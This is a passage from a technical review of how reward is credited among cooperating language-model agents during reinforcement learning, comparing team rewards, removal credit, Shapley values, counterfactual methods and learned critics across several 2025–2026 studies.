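| Team reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo training, four independent copies | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team reward, with messages, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Solo training, four independent copies, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

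The trained team scored 19 points lower without messages. But the gap was already 15 points before reinforcement learning began, so most of the benefit of communication came from the demonstrations. Training on the team reward raised the communicating team's score by only about five points. Without demonstrations, 200 updates on the team reward did not produce useful cooperation, and the team did about as well as four independent copies.

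The team without messages is also a fairly weak baseline. Every agent sees the doors in the same order, and the agents on this team tended to try the same door first, so they often failed when the exit was behind the third door. The solo-trained agents, whose demonstrations had never included messages, spread their first moves almost evenly over the three doors. The communicating team led four of these agents by nine points, but the lead was not statistically significant after Jha and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. With six agents the lead was seven points and was significant after the correction. With eight it had practically disappeared, because that many independent searchers nearly always find the exit.

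Individual rewards did as well as the team reward here. Jha and colleagues explain that there is no dilemma, because an agent can reach the exit itself and its teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. This explains why agents read messages, but does not fully explain why they send them. The attempt ends when the first agent reaches the exit, and only that agent earns an individual reward, so a helpful report could let a teammate get there first.

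The individually rewarded agents may also have kept sharing because they had learned it from the demonstrations and had too little time, or too weak an incentive, to unlearn it. Teams that had learned from the script kept its two kinds of message, the claim and the report, almost unchanged throughout reinforcement learning. In the numbers task, by contrast, individually rewarded agents started without demonstrations.

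### How much of the organisation was learned

The agents in *s3* had no assigned roles, but their prompts included advice on how to work together. In the numbers task, the prompt had instructions to share their number, read their teammates' messages and keep track of who had sent what, along with an example of a suitable broadcast. The request at the end of that example still appeared in 23% of messages late in training, and the example's number, forty-two, accounted for a quarter of all the numbers that agents misstated. In the maze, the advice was to try complementary approaches and tell partners which part they were investigating. Training taught the models to follow such advice reliably and efficiently, which is a real achievement for models of this size, but they did not have to come up with these strategies themselves.

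The use of small models also limits what we can conclude about larger ones. A much stronger model could probably follow the instructions for the numbers task without training. On a task that is hard for a strong model, each attempt would take far more compute, and 51,000 attempts might be impossible.

Each condition had only one training run, so the six rounds of testing measure how much one trained model's results vary between tests, not how much results vary between training runs. Chance differences between training runs could explain a gap of five or nine points in the maze, but they are very unlikely to explain the 80-point gap between team and individual rewards in the numbers task.

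On November 26, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a reproduction of the numbers task. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, Burtenshaw and Rasul (2026) put the cost of their example at roughly $50 for five hours on two graphics processors. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a larger first run of 75 updates, with 256 team attempts each. Success rose from 6.6% over the first five updates to 82.3% over the last five. The team of models solved 26 of 32 new problems (81%), but with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%.

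Hugging Face's developers also ran the smaller version, with 50 updates of about 150 attempts each, and reached 60.9% on new problems. The team reward's success on this task was therefore not a chance result of one run. Neither run repeated the individual rewards, the imitation or the maze, so those comparisons still rest on single runs.

In the first reproduction, only 18% of teams had each agent broadcast exactly once after 75 updates, up from 4%, and teams still wrote about 8,000 tokens per attempt. Teams had achieved most of their success before developing the orderly exchange that Jha and colleagues saw after 200 updates. Training still helped far more than giving the untrained team extra attempts. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that the untrained team solved 37.5% of problems with eight attempts, using about 103,000 tokens per problem, while the trained team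 solved 82.3% with one attempt, using about 8,000.

### An organisation with a built-in CEO

*Avalon-M1* tests a shared advantage on a much larger scale. Zarov and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters (about 12 billion active per token) on 147 kinds of task, including software projects, financial trading and research. They trained every agent, whereas the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the orchestrator and added other reward terms.

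This team has far more built-in structure than the swarm. One agent starts as CEO and must plan an organisation before work begins. It can choose each specialist's tools, open channels on the message board and wait for others to finish. Specialists have a tool for reporting to the CEO. All agents share files and can read any teammate's full record of work. Before reinforcement learning, the model had also learned from 38,374 examples written by another model, GLM-5.2.

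The collective reward starts from the total reward the organisation earns from the task before the time limit. Zarov and colleagues favoured tasks that reward partial progress, measured for example by the share of software tests passed, the points scored in a game or the return on a portfolio. If a task gives a reward only at the end, stopping it early can leave nothing to learn from. This choice of tasks partly substitutes for intermediate rewards by making a total of exactly zero less common, although every agent still receives the same credit for that total.

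They then added three penalties:

- 0.1 per token for a turn with a malformed tool call;
- 0.05 per token for a step whose tool call caused an error;
- an amount for each specialist that the CEO could have hired but did not, with a weight that depends on the task.

They also excluded some material from training, such as long runs of repeated text. On some tasks where rewards could be negative, they excluded attempts that received zero reward, so that the agents would not learn to avoid losses by doing nothing.

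The hiring penalty complicates the claim that the agents learned to work together from the result alone. It was meant to make the model practise working in an organisation even when one agent might have done as well. So the fact that the CEO hires many specialists does not show that the task reward favours large teams. How the specialists divide the work is better evidence for the claim, since no penalty controls it.

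That division changed over 200 updates. In software projects, the share of hires with a title such as Lead Engineer rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads mostly wrote code rather than managing others. They spent 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. Those specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as an ordinary colleague's. The share of opening plans that split the program into components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder and others testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

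The reward plausibly contributed to these changes. Among attempts at the same task, organisations that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average. The best level of coordination was 5–15% of working time for small teams and 15–20% for large ones. But Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in CEO, the examples and the model's earlier training on human text may have shaped the roles. For example, the model could have learned the Lead Engineer role from text about software companies.

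The average score on 16 tests outside the training tasks, across four team sizes, also rose, from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. It is harder to tell whether the organisation itself caused the improvement. Zarov and colleagues compared the trained model working in four ways: alone, as an organisation with up to eight hires, alone but made to write as many tokens as that organisation, and as eight separate agents, with another copy of the model choosing between their answers.

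| Test | One agent | Organisation | One agent, as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Difficult searches (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

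The organisation beat one ordinary agent on 12 of 16 tests, and by 3.6 points on average over all 16. On those 12 tests, one agent writing as many tokens as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the total gain, though Jha and colleagues give the figure as three fifths. Eight separate agents came within a point of the organisation on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more computation on each task and did not require teamwork.

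The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time that one agent needed to write the same number of tokens, and in just over half the time of the eight separate agents. These times are estimates that assume fixed speeds for reading and writing text and leave out delays on busy servers.

The comparison is also limited by how the model was trained, which better testing of the same model cannot fix. About 90% of the training tokens came from organisations, so the model had far more practice working in a team than alone. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a second model entirely as a single agent on the same tasks. That model might have done better alone, which would shrink the organisation's lead further.

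These results support the claim that one shared advantage is enough for teams of up to nine. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches, growing from 200 groups of attempts to as many as 900, because a shared reward is noisy. They doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents. They did not train the same organisation with individual credit, so nobody knows whether individual credit would have reached the same scores with fewer attempts.

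## Dividing the result among the agents

In the numbers task, individual rewards backfired because each agent earned credit only for its own list, regardless of how it affected its teammates. Agents can instead receive separate rewards that all come from the final result, with each agent's reward depending on how that result would have changed if the agent had acted differently or been absent.

### Comparing the result with an alternative

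Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied such rewards for large groups of learning programs. Let $G(a_i, a_{-i})$ be the team's result when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$, and let $d_i$ be some default action. The difference reward is

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i})$$

The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so any change in its action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's result by the same amount. Subtracting that term also removes much of the effect of teammates' luck on the reward. For example, if nine agents' contributions simply add up, the other eight appear in both terms and cancel.

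If the default is to do nothing, $D_i$ measures what the team would lose without the agent. Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility". In one of their test problems, people each choose a night to visit a bar, which is less enjoyable when too few or too many come. In their earlier work on this problem, the difference reward had produced results orders of magnitude better than the team reward. They later found that an average action is usually a better default than absence, because it is closer to what the agent would otherwise have done. In the bar problem, the average is a fraction of a visit on every night. Nobody can make such a visit, but enjoyment can still be calculated for it. This kind of default isn't available for language models, because messages can't be averaged.

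One can instead average the results of an agent's possible actions. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, did so in a method called COMA. During training, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the team's final reward, $Q$, from the situation $s$ and everyone's actions. An agent's advantage is the prediction for its actual action minus the average prediction for all its possible actions:

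$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\,Q(s, a', a_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_i(a')$ is the probability that the agent would choose action $a'$. COMA needs neither a default action nor extra simulations.

In the data-science pipeline, this calculation assigns the blame for the missing file to the Data Engineer. Suppose the Data Engineer saves the test file half the time, and the team succeeds in half of those runs. The predicted result is 0.5 with the file and 0 without it, so the average is 0.25, and forgetting the file gives the Data Engineer an advantage of −0.25. The file is already missing when the Modeler acts, so every model it could fit leads to a result of 0. Its advantage is therefore 0, and it gets none of the blame. However, the critic must first learn that a missing file leads to failure.

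COMA beat other methods with critics in StarCraft battles, although PPO with only the team reward later did as well as such methods in the same game. COMA's critic outputs one prediction for each possible action, which is practical for a soldier with a short list of moves but not for a language model that can write almost anything. The method in *The Trace Is the State* (2026) instead returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes another message, and lets the rest of the team finish. If the agents communicate only through a shared text, the text up to that point is enough to restart the team. A pipeline that also writes files would have to restore those too.

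Holding teammates' actions fixed makes sense for teammates that have already acted. *COSAC* (2026), which studies teams that act in a fixed order, separates these upstream agents from the downstream agents, which have yet to respond. A Modeler that receives different files will write different code, so a fair comparison has to let its code change.

### Shapley values

Suppose agent A would score 0.5 alone, agent B would score 0.2 alone, and together they score 0.8. An agent's removal credit, the difference reward with absence as the default, is the amount the team's score falls without that agent. This is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for A and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for B. The credits add up to 0.9, more than the team's score of 0.8. Working together adds 0.1 to the sum of the solo scores, and removal credit counts that 0.1 twice, once for each agent.

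The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, divides the team's result among the agents. Each agent receives the improvement that follows when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

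These credits add up to 0.8. For $n$ agents, with $v(S)$ the score of a group $S$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The sum covers every group $S$ that leaves out agent $i$, and the fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before agent $i$.

Shapley values are easy to compute when a team only pools its findings. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of any subgroup as the score of its members' combined claims, which a program can calculate without running the agents again. Suppose there are four true findings, and the score adds 1/4 for each one reported and subtracts 1/4 for each false claim. Agent A reports two true findings. Agent B reports one of the same findings and one false claim. The team scores 0.25, so a team reward would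 give each agent 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.375 for A and −0.125 for B, because the agents share the credit for the duplicate finding and only B is penalized for the false claim.

An agent's credit is only as good as the score it is calculated from. He and colleagues show that if the score counts true findings and ignores false ones, adding a claim raises the expected score however unlikely the claim is to be true. If the score is F1, which also penalizes false claims, a new claim raises the expected score when its probability of being true exceeds half the current F1.

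A fair division can still be a bad training signal. In the earlier example, agent A scores 0.5 alone and agent B scores 0.2. Suppose A stops solving problems itself and writes plans for B instead, so that its solo score falls to 0.2 while the team's score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A's Shapley value falls from 0.55 to (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45, so training on it would discourage a change that helps the team. A's removal credit, by contrast, rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Ben-Gal and Tong explain that, except when one agent is removed from the full team, comparisons that delete agents measure only smaller teams, and a change that improves a smaller team need not improve the full one. Averaging over what the missing agents normally write, instead of deleting their outputs, removes the problem.

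Some papers use Shapley's name loosely. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner and several workers with a method named after Shapley, but the method gives each worker its removal credit. It adds this credit to a shared reward for the final answer and a reward for valid tool calls. With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 32.6% on four question-answering tests, compared with 30.8% for an earlier planner-and-worker method that used only a shared reward. The two methods also differ in other ways, including the tool reward, so the 1.8-point gap cannot be attributed to the credit alone.

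### Rewarding only the selected agent

When a router picks one of several answers to deliver, it is a mistake to reward only the agent that wrote it, and Ben-Gal and Tong show why. In their example, the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2.

| Who is right | Team's average reward | Agent 1's average reward if only the selected agent earns | Agent 1's removal credit |
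|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are right, agent 1 adds nothing but still earns 0.8 for being selected. In every row, agent 1's reward exceeds its contribution by the amount agent 2 loses by not being selected.

This matters when an agent can influence the router. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time, agent 2 is right 90% of the time, and the router picks each equally often. The team succeeds 75% of the time. If agent 1 learns a more confident style that raises its chance of being selected to 80%, its own average reward increases from 0.30 to 0.48, while the team's success rate falls to 66%. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the selected agent trains it to maximize its own expected reward from being selected. The bias disappears if the agent's answer cannot influence the router's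 choice.

They calculated this rule's exact effect in eight small artificial systems, and in all eight it produced a worse team than the shared reward did. In their measurements on language models, the predicted bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Less noise, same goal

Removal credit avoids this bias because it subtracts a quantity that does not depend on the agent's own output, which changes individual updates but not their average. Ben-Gal and Tong conclude that a valid contribution signal moves the agents, on average, in exactly the same direction as the shared reward, so it can help only by making the updates less noisy.

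Even a shared reward can discourage free-riding, a problem often cited in favor of individual credit. Suppose an idle agent has a teammate that succeeds alone 70% of the time. Under a shared reward with the average subtracted, the idle agent receives +0.3 in 70% of attempts and −0.7 in the rest. These rewards average to zero, though a run of lucky attempts can reinforce idleness for a while. If useful work would raise the success rate to 80%, it earns 0.1 more than idleness on average under both the shared reward and removal credit. The difference may just become visible sooner with removal credit.

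Whether it does depends on three sources of noise. Let $\omega_i$ be the squared length of $\psi_i$, the direction that makes agent $i$'s output more likely, $\beta$ the signal's baseline, $B^*$ the best possible baseline, and $\zeta$ the random error in the signal. The variance of the agent's update is

$$\text{minimum} + \mathbb{E}\left[\omega_i(\beta - B^*)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\omega_i\,\zeta^2\right]$$

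No signal of this form can remove the minimum. The middle term grows as the baseline moves away from the best one, and the last term comes from estimating the signal with limited data.

The last term can outweigh everything gained elsewhere. In the three-agent tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exact removal credit would have had 37% as much noise as the shared reward. But computing it requires a grade for every answer, and Ben-Gal and Tong graded only the selected one during training. They therefore estimated the other grades with a model and corrected the estimates using the observed grades. The resulting credit estimate was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15 times as noisy at the end.

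Dividing by the router's probabilities caused the problem. Suppose a router picks agent 1 98% of the time and agents 2 and 3 1% each. Without agent 1, it would pick each of the other two half the time. When it does pick agent 2, the correction multiplies the gap between that single grade and the expected grade by 0.5/0.01 = 50. A revised signal without this division had 73% as much noise as the shared reward, but it did not improve the training of three agents.

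Removal credit did help teams of nine agents, where the router picked at random and its probabilities therefore never became small. With each signal at its best learning rate, agents trained on removal credit gained 5.5 percentage points more than those trained on the shared reward (uncertainty range 0.1 to 20 points). A random router also makes it harmless to reward only the selected agent. Removal credit beat that rule in 21 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance. The nine-agent test supports reducing noise but does not show that removal credit is the best way to do it.

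### A thinker and a solver

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tested a removal-credit method called CCPO on two agents that depend on each other. A Thinker writes reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer.

1. The team makes four attempts at a problem, each with a new message from the Thinker.
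2. The Solver also answers the problem four times without any message.
3. The Thinker's raw credit for each attempt is the joint result minus the result of one solo answer: +1 if only the joint answer is right, −1 if only the solo answer is right, and 0 if the two results are the same.
4. The training program rescales these credits and compares them within the group, as GRPO does.

The Solver needs a different rule because removing it would leave no answer. Its reward mixes the joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result when the Thinker has helped in the past. If the Thinker has made no difference on average, the two results get equal weight. The Solver therefore also has an incentive to do well alone, which the team's result by itself would not provide.

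Li, Tian and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 problems. They compared CCPO with a shared reward on held-out problems of the same kind (MATH500) and on four other tests.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
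| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons that Li, Tian and colleagues report. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so a ten-point difference there looks large but amounts to four problems. On AIME25, which has 30 problems, the shared reward scored higher for both models with reported results. The researchers ran each condition once, and chance can easily move a MATH500 score by two points. CCPO also used extra computation to produce the solo answers.

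CCPO's advantage shrank with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts the probability of whole answers rather than single tokens. Across two models and a mixed pair, CCPO was better in seven comparisons, worse in five and equal in three. For OLMo 3 7B, CCPO lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li, Tian and colleagues observe that the shared reward is especially competitive where the Solver can already solve many problems alone. Removing the Thinker from three trained teams lowered MATH500 accuracy by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points, so the Thinker contributed little in two of them.

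Better credit for the Thinker may also not have produced the gains, because the solo answers are independent of the Thinker's messages. Suppose all four joint attempts succeed and two of the four solo answers happen to be wrong. Two of the Thinker's messages then receive positive advantages and two receive negative ones, only because of the solo answers they were paired with. A shared reward would have given all four an advantage of zero. Subtracting the average solo result from every attempt would not help, because GRPO compares the attempts with one another and the subtracted number cancels out. The underlying noise in the Thinker's reward comes from how well the Solver happens to use a message, and measuring that would take several Solver answers to the same message. Any real gains may instead have come from the Solver's practice at working alone.

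In the second method, SEPO, each agent rates itself and its partner. An outside check first gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The ratings then adjust each agent's reward by at most 0.2. A high rating raises the reward after a success and lowers it after a failure. Right answers therefore always earn more than wrong ones, but if every attempt in a group succeeds, the ratings alone determine the advantages. An agent that expects the team to succeed can also gain by rating itself highly, and Li, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may be open to exploitation. With GSPO, SEPO beat the shared reward in six comparisons, lost in three and tied in six.

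### A separate rule for failures

When a team fails completely, there is no reward to divide, so *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes one rule for successes and another for failures.

After a success, each agent's credit is its Shapley value. Computing this requires scores for smaller groups of agents, which come from replaying the attempt up to the first turn of a missing agent, then letting the remaining agents continue while a stand-in takes the missing agent's turns. A judge labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it supported the agent's overall contribution, and these labels determine how the agent's credit is spread over its messages.

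After a failure, another judge looks for the first message that put the team off course. It uses binary search, checking whether the attempt was still on track halfway through and then repeating the check within the half that contains the error, so ten messages take about four checks. The faulty message and a better alternative form a training pair. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn credit. In the pipeline, the judge should identify the Data Engineer's failure to save the test file as the first error, and an Analyst that rebuilt the file would not share the blame.

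Yang and colleagues offer theory without experiments. One of their guarantees, that an agent's message credits always add up to its Shapley value, fails under their own formulas. Suppose an agent has a Shapley value of 0.6 and three messages with labels +1, +1 and −1. Each message gets a third of that value, with the sign of its label, so the credits add up to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, not 0.6. The guarantee holds only if the agent has at least one positive label and no negative ones. The agents' credits may not add up to the team's result either. If the stand-ins are competent models that would score 0.3 on their own, Shapley values divide only the part of the real team's score above 0.3.

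### Redundant and indispensable agents

Suppose a team succeeds if either of two agents gives the right answer, and both do. Removing either one changes nothing, so each gets zero removal credit, while the Shapley value gives each half. Zero is reasonable for training, because an agent's answer matters only when its teammate is wrong, and removal credit then rewards a right answer in full. If each agent is right 90% of the time, however, an agent can learn from this credit in only one attempt in ten. It would also be a mistake to use removal credit to decide which agents to remove, since removing both would leave the team with no answer.

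A related danger is that credit can change the planner's goal. In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, the planner receives the shared reward plus an amount proportional to the average removal credit of its workers, with negative credits counted as zero. Suppose each worker finds a needed fact 80% of the time. With one worker, the team succeeds 80% of the time, and the average credit is 0.8. With two independent workers, it succeeds 96% of the time, but each is indispensable in only 16% of attempts, so the average credit is 0.16. If the weight on the credit term is more than a quarter of the weight on the final answer, the planner earns more by sending one worker, although two would make the team more reliable.

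Two agents may be useful only together, so that either alone scores 0 and both together score 1. Each then has a removal credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2, which is more than the team's score. This excess is harmless in training, which only requires comparing an agent's possible outputs, so the credits need not add up to any particular total. Ben-Gal and Tong use this case to show that no single number can describe what such an agent is worth in every team, since it contributes 0 without its partner and 1 with it.

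A more serious limitation is that removal credit adds no information when every agent in a chain is indispensable. If the Data Engineer, the Modeler or the Analyst is missing, the pipeline submits no predictions and scores 0, so each agent's removal credit equals the team reward. Comparing alternative actions, as COMA does, can still distinguish the agents' contributions. But final results alone provide little training signal when every alternative fails, so individual credit does little to solve the problem of rare success.

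### Teammates in unfamiliar situations

Removing an agent can also put the others in a situation they were never trained for. Suppose the trained team succeeds 80% of the time and the Solver alone succeeds 70%, which gives the Thinker an average credit of 0.1. If the Solver's success rate alone then falls to 50% because it no longer trains without the Thinker, the Thinker's credit rises to 0.3 even though its messages are no better.

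This need not distort the Thinker's training, because the solo result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. It does distort anything that uses the size of the credit, such as CCPO's weighting of the Solver's two results or a developer's decision about whether the Thinker is worth running. Replacing an agent's message with another it might have written gives its teammates the kind of input they usually receive, but the comparison then shows whether the message was better than usual, not whether the team needs the agent at all.

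### The cost of asking "what if"

Foerster and colleagues point out that every difference reward needs its own simulation. With nine agents, each attempt needs up to nine extra runs, or ten times the original computation if each extra run is a full one. In Ben-Gal and Tong's nine-agent test, removal credit had 9% as much noise as the shared reward, which is equivalent to about eleven times as many attempts. Extra runs would therefore have been only slightly better than using the same computation for more attempts with the shared reward. With three agents, they would have taken four times the computation for a gain equivalent to about 2.4 times as many attempts. Ben-Gal and Tong avoided extra runs because their agents worked independently, so removing one left the others' answers unchanged.

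Extra runs that start partway through an attempt take less compute because they reuse everything before that point. Shapley values take more, since nine agents form 512 possible groups, counting the empty one, and even sampling ten orders in which the agents could join can require up to 90 runs per attempt.

Random differences between the original run and the extra one also add noise. If each run independently succeeds half the time, the difference between their results has a variance of 0.5. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this variance by using the same random numbers in both runs after the changed action. If this gave the two results a correlation of 0.8, the variance would fall to 0.1. The benefit is likely to be smaller when the changed action leads to very different text, because the same random numbers then select different words.

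## Estimating the value of each turn from final results

Final results can show when an attempt went right or wrong as well as which agent helped, and nobody has to judge the quality of a step. The value of an unfinished attempt is its chance of eventual success given everything that has happened so far, and the credit for a turn is the change in that chance:

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t), \qquad c_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})$$

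Here $h_t$ is the history after turn $t$, including messages, tool outputs and files. In 1988, Richard Sutton described how to learn from such changes. According to *TRACE* (2026), work from 2024 turned them into a process reward for language models.

In the data-science pipeline, suppose the team starts with a 30% chance of success.

| Turn | Value afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer looks through the raw data | 0.3 | 0 |
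| Data Engineer cleans the data well | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Data Engineer saves the training files but forgets `X_test.pkl` | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Modeler fits a sound model | 0.2 | 0 |
| Analyst reports the missing file and submits nothing | 0 | −0.2 |

The team lost most of its chance of success in the third turn. The value did not drop to zero because the Analyst sometimes rebuilds the test file from the raw data. This time it only reported the error, which lowered the value by 0.2. The report was honest and useful to the developers, but the value measures only the chance of success.

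The good cleaning earns +0.3 whatever happens later. 40% of the attempts that reach this point still fail, and under a team reward, training on each failure makes good cleaning less likely.

These values hold only for the team as it currently behaves. If the Analyst learned to rebuild the file every time, the Data Engineer would receive almost no penalty for forgetting it, and training would no longer discourage the mistake. In practice, nobody knows the true values, so the method's usefulness depends on how well developers can estimate them.

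### Restarting from the same point

The most direct way to estimate a turn's value is to return to that point in the attempt, let the team finish from there many times, and count the successes. Math-Shepherd (2023) labelled the steps of mathematical solutions this way, without human annotators. Written mathematics suits the approach because restarting only requires copying the text so far.

Restarts take a lot of compute because the estimates are noisy. A value $V$ estimated from $M$ restarts has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/M}$. If the value is about 0.5 before and after a turn, eight restarts at each point give the turn's credit a standard error of 0.25, nearly as large as the credit for good cleaning. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 200 restarts at each point. Even eight restarts after each of the first nine turns of a ten-turn attempt add 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 turns, equivalent to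 36 full attempts.

*ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters took three to six seconds per step, which made restarts with the model itself too slow. Its faster method finishes each attempt with random actions, so it estimates the chance that random behaviour would succeed. That chance may be informative in a simple game but would be practically zero in the pipeline.

*TreeHCA* (2026) points out that ordinary attempts may also contain few alternatives at the turns that matter most. Its method branches into several continuations and credits each turn according to how those continuations end.

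Some points in an attempt cannot be restored. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file. Copying the chat log is not enough if the attempt also changed something outside it. In the credit-assignment survey, Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden condition determines the agent's action and every recorded attempt succeeds. These records are consistent with the action either raising or lowering the chance of success by 50 percentage points.

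### Comparing actions taken from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that estimates credit without restarts. It finds states, such as a web page or room, that recur by chance across eight attempts at the same task, and compares the actions the agent took there.

An example in the GiGPO paper comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item on a results page, goes back, then opens and buys the first item, which is the correct one. In another, it clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the correct item. GiGPO discounts later rewards, so an action receives less the longer success takes to follow. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%, and the purchase comes one step after the agent opens the first item and three steps after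 it opens the second, the clicks on the first item, the second item and "next page" receive 0.9, 0.729 and 0. Subtracting their mean of 0.543 gives +0.357, +0.186 and −0.543. This ranks the clicks correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from the mistake.

GiGPO adds this comparison to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. Averaged over three training runs with Qwen2.5-7B, success rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.2% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. The additional calculations took about half a second of a six-minute iteration.

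More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld recurred, partly because untrained agents often return to earlier states. Agents that write free text and code will rarely produce exactly the same state twice. Where no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest matching similar states rather than identical ones, but did not test this.

### Training a critic

A critic predicts the final reward from the history, so it can estimate the value of states that never recur. It learns from finished attempts, in which every point is labelled by how the attempt ended. Once trained, it can estimate the value after each turn without restarts.

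A critic typically doubles the memory that training needs, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives this as one reason most developers chose GRPO instead. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), updates to the agent use only the critic's predictions and never the attempt's actual result. The paper acknowledges that this requires an accurate critic.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic can predict results reasonably well and still be a poor guide to individual actions. Suppose one action leaves the agent with a 60% chance of success and another leaves it with 50%, while the critic predicts 52% and 56%. Both predictions are within eight points of the true values, which would be excellent accuracy across tasks whose chances of success range from 0 to 100%. But training would favour the worse action, because the critic rates it higher.

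To measure the problem, researchers restarted agents from the same point with different actions, ran each action several times, and checked whether the critic's ranking of the actions matched the results. On ALFWorld and WebShop, a standard PPO critic became less accurate the further a decision was from the end of the attempt. For the most distant third of decisions, its rankings were close to chance. The test may exaggerate this decline. Agents have more time to recover from early mistakes, so early actions may differ less in value, which would also make rankings based on a limited number of restarts less reliable.

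SCALE gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability of success. An action's credit is the change in that probability plus later changes, each weighted less than the one before. SCALE adds this credit to PPO's usual advantage, but gives the credit less weight when the predictions are unreliable and none when they are no better than always guessing the average success rate.

With Qwen2.5-7B, SCALE succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks. The best of the other methods reached 94.5% and 79.7%, and PPO reached 80.4% and 68.7%. The PPO figures exactly match those of Feng and colleagues, so they may not come from new runs.

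Experiments on two tests of tool use, with Qwen3-8B, give a better idea of where the gains came from.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75% | 49.12% |
| Critic predicts success, but its predictions give no credit | 46.25% | 43.97% |
| Critic predicts only the return | 43.25% | 39.91% |
| Credit from the one-turn change in predicted success | 39.75% | 31.14% |
| PPO | 36.25% | 26.68% |

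With a critic that predicted only the return, as PPO's does, SCALE still beat PPO by 7 and 13 points, so something other than the success prediction must account for part of its lead. Crediting each action with only the immediate change in predicted success, as in the pipeline table above, did worse than giving no such credit. This method is sound if the predictions are accurate, but the difference between two imperfect predictions can be mostly error. Including later changes makes the credit depend more on the actual outcome.

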